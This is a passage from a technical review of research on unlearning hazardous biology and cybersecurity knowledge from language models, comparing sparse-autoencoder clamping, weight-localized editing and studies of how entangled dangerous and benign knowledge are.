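Karvonen and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the layer. They tested SAEs at three depths in Gemma-2-2b and the larger Gemma-2-9b, with dictionaries of up to a million features. At the deepest of the three layers, scores were near zero in both models whatever the dictionary size, meaning that clamping removed almost nothing within the limit. Scores were better at earlier layers. The oldest SAE design did about as well at unlearning as newer ones but worse on most of the other tests, so better results on those tests did not clearly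 lead to better removal.

### Deciding whether to intervene

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, argued that the fault lay in the intervention. Ordinary clamping acts on any token where a chosen feature is active, even a stray biological term in a history question. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first looks at the whole prompt. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens, it computes

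$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{at least one chosen feature is active on token } t\bigr],$$

which is the share of tokens that activate any of the chosen features. The threshold is the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on general Wikipedia text, so about one ordinary passage in twenty would exceed it. If a prompt is below the threshold, the model runs unchanged. If it is above, the method clamps all the chosen features on every token. The best version for biology used 20 features and a clamp of −500.

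The test model was Gemma-2-2b-it, which answers 522 of the WMDP biology questions and 275 of the cybersecurity questions correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices. The reported result for each method comes from the version with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99 per cent of the original MMLU accuracy.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU after the biology edit | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU after the cybersecurity edit |
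|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 52.7% | 99.2% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 26.7% | 99.7% |

The original model scores 100 per cent because the test includes only questions it always gets right. Dynamic SAE Guardrails lowers its score to near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the reduction in side effects comes from looking at the whole prompt. When Muhamed and colleagues used their features with ordinary clamping, strong clamps still removed the knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. Their way of choosing features helped too, lowering WMDP accuracy by 8 per cent on average compared with the earlier selection method.

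They choose features by average squared strength, and offer a derivation to justify it. Suppose that raising feature $j$ by one unit always shifts the model's output by the same vector $u_j$, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average effect of zeroing the feature, measured as the divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, is then

$$\text{influence}(j) = \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j^2\bigr].$$

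A feature that is much stronger on hazardous text than on other text would therefore matter more for the hazardous text. But the formula assumes that $u_j$ is the same in every context, and Hoang and colleagues found that this is true of very few features. The formula also describes setting a feature to zero, while the method clamps it to −500. The experiments support the choice of features better than the derivation does.

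The more serious doubt is whether the method impairs answers to ordinary biology questions. Muhamed and colleagues again measured MMLU accuracy on history, geography, computer science and human aging in the biology experiment, and replaced computer science with biology in the cybersecurity experiment. Each time, they left out the subject closest to the target, where a method that reacts to the topic of a prompt would do the most harm. A student's question about how vaccines work could easily activate enough of the chosen features to exceed the threshold. Human aging, the closest of the four subjects to biology, was the only one to lose accuracy in the biology experiment. It fell to 97.6 per cent, a loss of only two questions.

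In another experiment, they chose 20 features just by searching an online catalogue of feature labels for "Biology", without using any hazardous text, and the method still did better than RMU. If general biology features are enough, this result also suggests that the method may mostly detect biology and disrupt the answer.

The limit on damage also affects the ranking. Under the 99 per cent rule, RMU leaves half of the biology questions intact. The experiments in *CRISP* had no such rule, and there RMU reduced Gemma-2-2b's score to 27.8 per cent on WMDP biology and lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 percentage points. The two biology scores cover different sets of questions, but RMU clearly looks much stronger when it is allowed to do more damage.

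### Changing the weights and testing larger models

All of these clamps leave the weights untouched, so they offer no protection once the weights are public. *CRISP* changes the weights instead. It selects features that are more active on hazardous virology than on general biology, then fine-tunes the model to suppress them on the hazardous text. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the activations on general biology.

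This is also the best test so far of harm to neighbouring knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP biology accuracy fell from 68.3 to 30.9 per cent, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 per cent. RMU did worse on both counts, lowering WMDP accuracy less, to 34.5 per cent, and ordinary biology accuracy more, to 67.8 per cent. Fluency dropped more sharply than ordinary biology accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the fluency of the model's text on biological subjects fell from 1.24 to 0.77, though it was lower still with RMU, at 0.56.

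This method's success doesn't prove that the chosen features hold the knowledge. The training loss also pushes down the average strength of all features on the hazardous text. In addition, the fine-tuning can change anything across several layers that helps produce the chosen features, whereas an ablation removes one direction at one point.

Most SAE experiments from 2026 use smaller models than this. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, tested models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on cybersecurity. In their method, ARIA, a simple classifier reads the SAE features while the model writes, and the system answers "I don't know" when the classifier detects the forbidden subject. ARIA lowered cybersecurity accuracy well below that of the fine-tuning methods and kept the MMLU score within 1 per cent of the original. Because it does not change the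 features, ARIA is a content filter that reads the model's activations, and it would work even if the model did not use the features.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that shifting the activations of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, away from those typical of hazardous text lowered its WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent and its MMLU accuracy from 58.9 to 58.1 per cent. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (2026) applies SAE interventions to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, but to control safety behaviour, not to remove knowledge. Both models are far smaller than the ones whose knowledge of biology worries developers most.

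### Why zeroing may fail

One possible reason is that the model spreads its knowledge of a virus over many features, so the others can still supply the answer when one is zeroed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that pushing a few features hard can change a model's behaviour even then, whereas zeroing removes a concept only if the experimenter has found every feature that carries it. That would explain the difference between zero and −20. Another possibility is that the feature only marks the topic, and the model gets its answer another way. Under either explanation, zeroing a single feature would do nothing. Zeroing every relevant feature would help tell them apart, because it would remove redundant knowledge but leave the answer intact if the features only marked the topic. No such test is reported for any of the biology experiments above.

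Some evidence from other tasks favours redundancy. When Hoang and colleagues zeroed nine features together, their model lost most of its ability to match words to labels. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) weakened larger groups in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They trained small models on facts about invented authors, then weakened the 50 to 500 features most specific to one author, multiplying the most specific feature by about 0.02 and the others by larger factors. In Llama 3.2 1B, with a dictionary of about 64,000 features, the model's prediction error rose six times as much on that author as on the others. Pushing features towards zero can therefore be selective even when the group is large. But a ratio of six could come from a large or a tiny loss of knowledge, and facts from recent fine-tuning may be easier to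 isolate than biology learned from years of scientific papers.

The SAE's dictionary of features may also be part of the problem. When Farrell and colleagues replaced Gemma-2-2b-it's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the prediction error on web text rose by 0.89. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to about 41 per cent of its former value. Zeroing features cannot remove information they don't capture, and these features evidently miss much of what the model uses.

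Even the concepts an SAE captures may have gaps. Training rewards it for using few features, so a narrow feature can activate in place of a broader one on some text. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption. In their example, a feature for words starting with S is active on 95 per cent of such words and, for no apparent reason, inactive on the rest. A feature for viruses might have similar gaps. Other features mix subjects. In *CRISP*, a feature with a label about flowers was also active on text about viral replication.

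Tests of whether larger dictionaries help have had mixed results. When Hatua and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 64,000 features, the ratio of intended to unintended damage rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large, but fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0, in GPT-2 Small. Karvonen and colleagues zeroed features for gender in a classifier meant to predict people's professions. Most SAE designs became worse at isolating the concept as their dictionaries grew, probably because the concept split into more pieces, but one design that learns broad and narrow features together improved.

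Zeroing features could also come too late, after the model has copied what it needs from the question to the last token, where it produces the answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that in spelling tasks, ablating features on the original word has no effect in later layers because the information has already moved. This could also explain why even strong clamps did almost nothing in the deepest layers tested, but nobody has traced whether information moves this way for biology questions.

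## Whether knowing where knowledge sits improves removal

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to estimate which layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, store each of 652 facts. They then tried to overwrite the facts at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1 per cent.

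This counts against the hope that an engineer can find the weights behind a dangerous capability and change only those. But it has two possible explanations. Causal tracing may have identified the wrong layers, in which case a better technique could still help. Or an edit may work without changing the weights that store the fact. To tell which is right, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is, and the simplest way to get one is to put the knowledge there themselves.

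### The right weights and random ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did this with the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of two models. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and earlier research links it to factual knowledge. Its output is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a list of weights called the neuron's value vector. When the neuron is active, it adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the model's activations. A value vector is therefore both a set of weights and a direction in activation space.

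Lee and colleagues first tested three existing localization methods on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The models had to forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and each method ranked the models' value vectors by relevance to that tenth. The researchers then ran the same unlearning procedure on each method's top 10 per cent of vectors and, as a control, on a random 10 per cent. To compare the results, they plotted how much a model retained against how much it forgot and measured the area under the curve, which would be 1 if the model forgot all of the target material and lost nothing else.

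The random vectors did better than all three methods in both models. They scored 0.529 in Llama, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the methods, and 0.582 in OLMo, compared with 0.508 to 0.542. In some follow-up tests with other settings, one of the methods did slightly better than the random vectors on this measure, but it still did worse on a second measure, which compares how much of the targeted knowledge has been removed by the time a model has lost 5 per cent of its general performance.

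The methods might have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on the authors it should remember, updating all its weights. They then chose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and trained the remaining authors into those vectors alone. Finally, they compared unlearning these authors by changing only those vectors with unlearning them by changing only a separate 10 per cent.

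Four unlearning methods, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. The wrong vectors did better in seven, and no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five runs per condition are too few to rule out a small advantage for the right vectors. But the average gap in area was never more than 0.018, so any advantage was probably too small to matter.

An edit can suppress knowledge without removing it by changing vectors that don't hold it. Suppose that $v_1$ holds the answer to a question, so that its neuron adds $m_1 v_1$ to the output. If another neuron, with vector $v_2$, is active on the same question with strength $m_2$, subtracting $(m_1/m_2)\,v_1$ from $v_2$ cancels the answer exactly and leaves $v_1$ unchanged.

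In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the edited model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. Changing the wrong vectors brought the outputs about as close as changing the right ones. Lee and colleagues judged forgetting by what the models produced and did not train the edited models further, so their results do not show whether an edit to the right vectors would last longer.

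### Personal data in chosen weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing where knowledge sits improves removal. They too put knowledge into weights they chose, because they saw no other way to check a localization method. Comparing it with another method isn't enough, since the two can agree on where a fact is and both be wrong.

The knowledge was personal data about 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The researchers divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which were most of the model's weights. Training text about someone in a group could update only that group's weights, a technique that builds on gradient routing. Ordinary text, which made up more than half of the training data, updated all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain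 set, so the data to remove and the data to keep were in different weights. The researchers did this with models of one and seven billion parameters, and tested unlearning only on data that the models could recite.

The experiment compared four methods. SimNPO fine-tunes the whole model. AlphaEdit and MemFlex change only selected parts. AlphaEdit selects them based on earlier causal tracing, while MemFlex compares how strongly the data to forget and the data to keep affect each part. The fourth method, called an oracle, receives the true list of weights that hold the data to forget and changes only those, using a very simple unlearning loss.

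To measure how well each method hit the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score $s$ for how much unlearning had changed it, or how far unlearning had reversed the change that came from learning the data. They then calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). If one picks a weight at random from those that hold the forget set and another from the rest, this is

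$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}}).$$

It is 1 if every weight that holds the data changed more than every weight that does not, and 0.5 if the changes are unrelated to where the data is. Each method was scored in whichever way suited it best. The results for email addresses were as follows.

| Method | Localization precision (AUC), 1B | Forget set still recalled, 1B | Retain set recalled, 1B | Change in MMLU, 1B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
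|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The oracle has high precision by construction, since it may change only the listed weights. SimNPO's result is more informative, because it removed most of the data even though the weights it changed had almost no relation to where the data was. Precision was nearly the same for all four kinds of data and both model sizes. The measure is strict, however, because it also depends on how many of the right weights a method changes. A method that changed only the most important 1 per cent of the right weights would score just 0.505.

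Knowing the location also seemed to limit the damage. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, whereas the oracle never lowered them by more than 1.5. But MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, removed about as much knowledge as the oracle and did about as little damage to MMLU scores. However, it made the model far less confident of the answers it should have kept.

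Boglioni and colleagues then trained the edited models further, on data about other people, and checked whether the removed data came back. Many of the email addresses that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had removed did, as did some that SimNPO had removed. The oracle's edits held up best, except on numerical data. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. An edit can therefore withstand this test without targeting the right weights.

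The comparison also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. None of the four methods applies the oracle's loss to the same number of wrong weights, so part of the oracle's advantage could come from changing fewer weights rather than the right ones.

The weights that held the data were scattered through nearly all the layers, because the researchers had picked each group's weights one by one at random. In early trials, groups made of whole neurons and attention heads had stored the data about equally well. An engineer with an exact list of weights does not need them to be close together. It is therefore reasonable to infer, although Boglioni and colleagues did not test this, that the oracle's advantage came from knowing which weights held data about the people to forget but not about the people to remember.

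### Looking up a fact and producing the answer

Nobody has such a list for a model trained in the ordinary way, but some ways of searching may work better than others. Research suggests that models recall facts in stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, MLPs in certain layers add information about the athlete, such as the sport, to the activations. Other components then carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) argues that causal tracing and similar techniques tend to identify the later stage, because they measure only effects on the final answer. Editing that stage would leave the sport in the activations, where a differently worded question might still elicit it.

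Guo and colleagues call the earlier stage fact lookup. To find it, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned three models with seven to nine billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either these MLPs, the components that causal tracing selected, random components, or the whole model.

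Only the edits to the lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple-choice questions. After those edits, the models gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than after any other edit. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. Models with edited lookup MLPs recovered about 20 per cent of the forgotten facts about the other half, while models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent. Classifiers could still predict the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, so the knowledge was evidently still there.

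This helps explain the result of Hase and colleagues, who used causal tracing. Guo and colleagues likewise found that edits based on similar techniques were often no better than updating the whole model. These techniques may not have helped because they located the wrong stage.

However, the evidence on relearning comes from a single task. In the other tasks, models either relearned the facts too easily for a fair test or did not relearn them at all, whichever weights the researchers had edited. When the researchers changed the answer for every athlete in a sport, most choices of weights worked about equally well. Removing a field of knowledge such as virology is probably more like changing the answers for a whole sport than changing the facts about 16 people.

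### Concepts with their own vector

A single value vector sometimes matters a great deal. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (published in 2025 as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*), Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for vectors that stand for one recognisable concept. They multiplied value vectors by the matrix that a model uses to turn its activations into next-token scores, which shows the tokens that each vector makes more likely. For one vector in Llama 2 7B, these included "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "magic".

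Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have about 350,000 value vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded some automatically, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each of the rest expressed a concept, and read the best ones themselves. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept the 285 for which this substantially changed the model's answers about the vector's concept but had little effect on its answers about other concepts.

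To ablate a concept, they added noise to its vector and then trained that vector alone to make the model worse at text about the concept. This changed less than 0.001 per cent of the model's weights, yet the overlap between the model's new answers and its original ones fell by 50 to 70 per cent. Ablating the vector for a different concept barely changed the answers.

Ordinary unlearning by fine-tuning changed the answers even more but left the vectors nearly identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Some prompts designed to get around the unlearning also made the vectors more active again. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning mostly suppressed the knowledge.

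The ablation clearly affected more than its target concept. For questions about five other concepts, the overlap with the original answers fell to 0.53 in Llama and 0.45 in OLMo, out of a possible 1, compared with 0.46 and 0.31 for questions about the target. The measure compares wording, so some of the changed answers may still have been correct.

Hong and colleagues also chose their concepts because each had a vector that mattered to the model's knowledge of it. The concepts are therefore a good test of whether an unlearning method reaches stored knowledge, but they don't show how many concepts are stored this way. Harry Potter and Netflix are narrow subjects with distinctive names, whereas knowledge of how pathogens spread has no such name and may well involve thousands of vectors.

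### Locating hazardous knowledge

The most direct evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, who tested a method called LOCUS on the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in WMDP. They used three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. For each hazardous prompt $x_h$, they wrote a benign one $x_b$ on the same topic. They then swapped the activations of one module at a time between the two prompts and gave the module the score

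$$C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x_h) - s(x_h;\, h \leftarrow b)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x_b;\, b \leftarrow h) - s(x_b)\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer, $h \leftarrow b$ means that the benign activation replaces the hazardous one, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The left-hand term is large if answering well depends on the module's hazardous activation. The right-hand term is large if inserting that activation is enough to raise $s$ on the benign prompt.

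LOCUS applies this test to whole layers and then to the parts of the highest-scoring layers, before picking individual weights within those parts. It weakens the directions in which hazardous and benign activations differ, except those the model also uses for general text. Further training then changes only the chosen weights.

The effect was partly concentrated, with the top 20 per cent of modules accounting for 47 to 58 per cent of it, depending on the model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent and kept 95.8 per cent of the model's general performance. Unlearning across the whole model lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8 per cent but kept only 87.4 per cent of general performance. The 38.9 per cent achieved with LOCUS is still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some of the knowledge remained available.

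Letting LOCUS change more weights brought little benefit. When it could change 1 per cent of the weights in the selected modules, WMDP accuracy was 41.2 per cent and the model kept 96.1 per cent of its general performance. At 5 per cent, WMDP accuracy fell only to 38.8 per cent, while the model kept 91.8 per cent of its general performance.

Das and Roy also found that editing a few selected modules generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more than editing the same number of random ones, though in several cases the gap narrowed as the number of modules grew. This is good evidence that location matters for a small edit. It would be stronger if the random modules came from the same layers as the selected ones, because Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone can explain most of an edit's success.

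An edit aimed at hazardous biology left the cybersecurity and chemistry scores almost unchanged, which shows that it did not damage technical knowledge in general. But vaccine research is much closer to the target than either subject, and the tests of general performance did not focus on benign biology. Further training also brought the hazardous knowledge back, although more slowly than after other methods.

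### Why the results differ

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing which weights hold the knowledge, but the other experiments showed some. Differences in experimental design could explain this.

| Study | How the researchers identified the location | Control with other weights | Further training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Trained the knowledge into it | Yes | No |
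| Boglioni and colleagues | Trained the knowledge into it and kept the retain set out | No | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Found the layers that look up the fact | Yes | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Read the concept from a value vector | Yes | No |
| Das and Roy | Swapped activations between prompts | Yes | Yes |

One difference between the studies is what counts as success. If a piece of knowledge can be cancelled without changing the weights that store it, testing the model's answers will not show whether an edit changed those weights. Further training or a new question format might. Guo and colleagues saw their clearest differences in such tests. SimNPO made the smaller LACUNA model forget far more than SimNPO's precision would suggest, but the model still leaked email addresses later. Lee and colleagues' result may therefore hold for a model's answers right after an edit but not for whether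 the knowledge is gone.

The experiments also differ in whether the forget set shared its weights with the retain set. Lee and colleagues trained the retain set into all the weights before adding the forget set, so both the right vectors and the wrong ones held knowledge the model was meant to keep, and changing either put that knowledge at risk. In LACUNA, the weights for the forget set held none of the retained people's data, although they did help with ordinary text. If this is why the oracle worked so well, finding the right weights helps much less when they also hold something worth keeping.

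The size of the edit may matter too. Lee and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the value vectors, which probably leaves many ways to cancel a few hundred facts. Das and Roy found that choosing the right location helped most when they changed only a few modules, and Hong and colleagues changed a single vector.

These explanations are compatible, but no experiment has tested them together. One could repeat the LACUNA experiment and, for comparison, apply the oracle's loss to an equal number of wrong weights. This would be done once with the retain set kept out of the right weights and once with it spread through the whole model. If the oracle's advantage disappeared in the second case, exclusivity would be the likely cause of the advantage.

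Researchers can find parts of an existing model that matter more than others for hazardous biology, and restricting an edit to those parts can reduce the damage to general performance. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that they can find the parameters that hold the knowledge. None of the five studies found its weights by looking for clusters of features, so clustering has not yet been shown to help with this step. Even a perfect map of the weights behind dangerous virology would not be enough for a clean removal if the knowledge is entangled, meaning that ordinary virology depends on the same weights.

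## How much dangerous and benign knowledge share

When an engineer deletes one feature, the damage to a neighbouring one depends on the angle between them and on the kind of edit.

### Deleting one direction near another

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be unit vectors in the directions of a hazardous feature and a benign one, with cosine similarity $c$. Removing everything along $d_1$ turns $d_2$ into $d_2 - c\,d_1$, which reduces its squared length by a fraction $c^2$. The reduction is 9 per cent at a similarity of 0.3 and 64 per cent at 0.8.

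Removing a whole subject means deleting many directions, and the losses add up. Suppose $k$ hazardous directions all have similarity $c$ with the benign one and similarity $r$ with one another. Deleting all of them removes this share of the benign direction's squared length:

$$\frac{k\,c^2}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With ten directions and $c = 0.3$, the loss is 90 per cent if the directions are perpendicular to one another, but about 24 per cent if $r$ is also 0.3. Deleting a tight hazardous cluster therefore damages the benign feature less than deleting the same number of scattered directions, as long as the directions in both sets are equally close to that feature.

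Zeroing an SAE feature differs from deleting its direction. If the activation is $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$, setting $f_1$ to zero leaves $f_2 d_2$ intact, however close the two directions are. The activation still has a component of size $c f_2$ along $d_1$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the directions, and later layers can read it. A weight edit that stops a layer from reading $d_1$ is more like deletion, because the layer then ignores that direction whichever feature contributed to it.

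An engineer could also protect the benign feature by deleting only the part of $d_1$ perpendicular to $d_2$. This leaves the benign direction intact, while the hazardous one keeps a fraction $c^2$ of its squared length. The remainder points along $d_2$, so it has the same effect on later layers as a weak activation of the benign feature. The deletion disables the capability only if the capability depends on the part of the hazardous feature that the benign one doesn't share.

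Features for law and biology are probably almost perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is 0.02, deleting one removes 0.04 per cent of the other's squared length. Features for hazardous and ordinary biology probably point in much more similar directions. Clustering by field should therefore help an engineer remove biology without harming law, but it may make it harder to remove hazardous biology without harming the rest of biology. This is an inference from the geometry, since researchers have found clusters mainly at a coarse scale.

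### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Testing whether entanglement causes collateral damage requires models that differ in entanglement but have the same training data and undergo the same unlearning. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six such models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026). The forget set was all biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text. The adjacent set covered medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, and the retain set was everything else.

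The researchers used selective gradient masking, a variant of gradient routing, to vary the entanglement. They applied it for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps and trained normally before that. To check that this worked, they averaged each text's final-layer activations into one point and measured how far apart the points for different subjects were. By three measures, biology became more separate from the other subjects as the share of masked training steps grew. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models are closer to two groups than to an even scale.

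Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) trains a model to get worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set. Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) trains it on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their original values. The third method was RMU. They stopped each run soon after the model became worse at biology than a model that had never trained on biology articles, because further decline would reflect general damage.

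The table compares the models at the point where the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4. This means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen to about 67 per cent of its former value. It shows how much more damage the most entangled model suffered than the least entangled ones.

| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
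| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, within overlapping margins of error | More, within overlapping margins of error |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The model trained without masking was the most entangled, so ordinary training gave the worst starting point for unlearning. The evidence is clearest for WGA. RMU did so little damage to any model that its fourfold difference is between two very small losses, and the model with 20 per cent masking did about as well as the least entangled ones. Entanglement made less difference to WDR, possibly because WDR's loss function doesn't include the forget set.

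Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method, selective gradient masking, may have changed more than entanglement. Localization is an obvious candidate, because the method also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the network. The experiment doesn't show which of the two changes reduced the damage, but it does rule out differences in the data or the unlearning method, which could have explained earlier results.

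The experiment separated biology from everything else, which is much easier than separating hazardous biology from ordinary biology. But it separated medicine and chemistry from biology about a third less than it did more distant subjects. The researchers suspect that medicine and chemistry articles contain some biology that the topic labels miss. The same problem would be worse when separating hazardous virology from the rest of virology.

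### Virology and computer security

The first results on removing dangerous knowledge already showed damage to the knowledge most closely related to it. The original version of the WMDP paper, from March 2024, used a forerunner of RMU called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT pushes activations away from those typical of a prompt about being an expert and towards those typical of a prompt about being a novice, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. Li and colleagues used CUT to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from two models.

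| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
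| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Both models' accuracy on virology fell close to chance, although Zephyr's average MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. In a later version of the paper, Li and colleagues replaced CUT with RMU and reported the same pattern. RMU preserved accuracy on college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced it on virology and computer security.

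One explanation is that textbook virology and hazardous virology are largely the same knowledge. Another, from Li and colleagues, is that their retain set of general Wikipedia text did nothing to protect virology. They suggested that later work use retain sets from neighbouring subjects.

*CRISP* protected general biology during training and got good results on school and college biology. But CUT had also preserved college biology fairly well, especially in Zephyr, so the *CRISP* result doesn't show whether a better retain set would preserve virology.

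Li and colleagues also removed three harmless fields from Zephyr-7B to see how this affected related MMLU subjects. Removing law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3 to 32.4 per cent, and removing economics lowered econometrics from 45.6 to 36.8 per cent. Removing physics lowered mathematics only from 34.6 to 33.5 per cent, but Zephyr was not far above guessing in mathematics to begin with. The damage varies so much between pairs of subjects that the result for one pair does not reliably predict the result for another.

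The boundary of hazardous biology is also hard to draw. The largest group of biology questions in the first version of WMDP (345 of 1,520) concerned viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues note that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but they judged that wide access to the knowledge would do the public little good. A model that loses this material loses something useful, even if the edit removes exactly what was intended.

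### How damage falls with distance

The WMDP results compare a few hand-picked subjects. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the spread of damage more systematically. They used a small separate language model to group Wikipedia passages into ten topics by meaning, and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They removed each of the 100 sets in turn from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods.

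The study measured each edited model's perplexity, the exponential of its average prediction error, on three kinds of text. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the forget set, Llama's perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages from the same topic and 2.4 on the other nine topics. The other two methods had far smaller effects, at most a factor of 1.65 even on the forget set. For every combination of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the rest of the same topic and smallest on the other topics.

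Perplexity can rise without the model losing any facts, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested Llama on them after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forget set, 3.6 points for other passages on the same topic and 2.9 points for passages on other topics. The last two drops are similar, and gradient ascent does nothing to protect the retained text, so much of the loss may be general damage to the model.

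The topics are also broad, since only ten cover the Wikipedia passages the researchers kept. Two passages in the same topic may have much less in common than a vaccine paper and a paper on making a virus more transmissible. An average over a topic could easily hide heavier damage to the text closest to the forget set.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They measured it relative to the intended effect:

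$$\rho = \frac{\log\bigl(P_e^{\text{after}} / P_e^{\text{before}}\bigr)}{\log\bigl(P_f^{\text{after}} / P_f^{\text{before}}\bigr)},$$

where $P_f$ is the perplexity on the forget set and $P_e$ the perplexity on the text being checked. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the text suffered as much as the forget set. Llama's average results with gradient ascent correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

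They trained simple statistical models to predict $\rho$ from 80 properties of the two texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and closeness in meaning. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the centres of the two sets of passages, as measured by the separate language model. They tested the predictions on topics left out of the training. With only information about the two centres, the predicted rankings of damage in Llama had correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual rankings, depending on the unlearning method. Using all 80 properties raised the correlation for two methods but not for the third.

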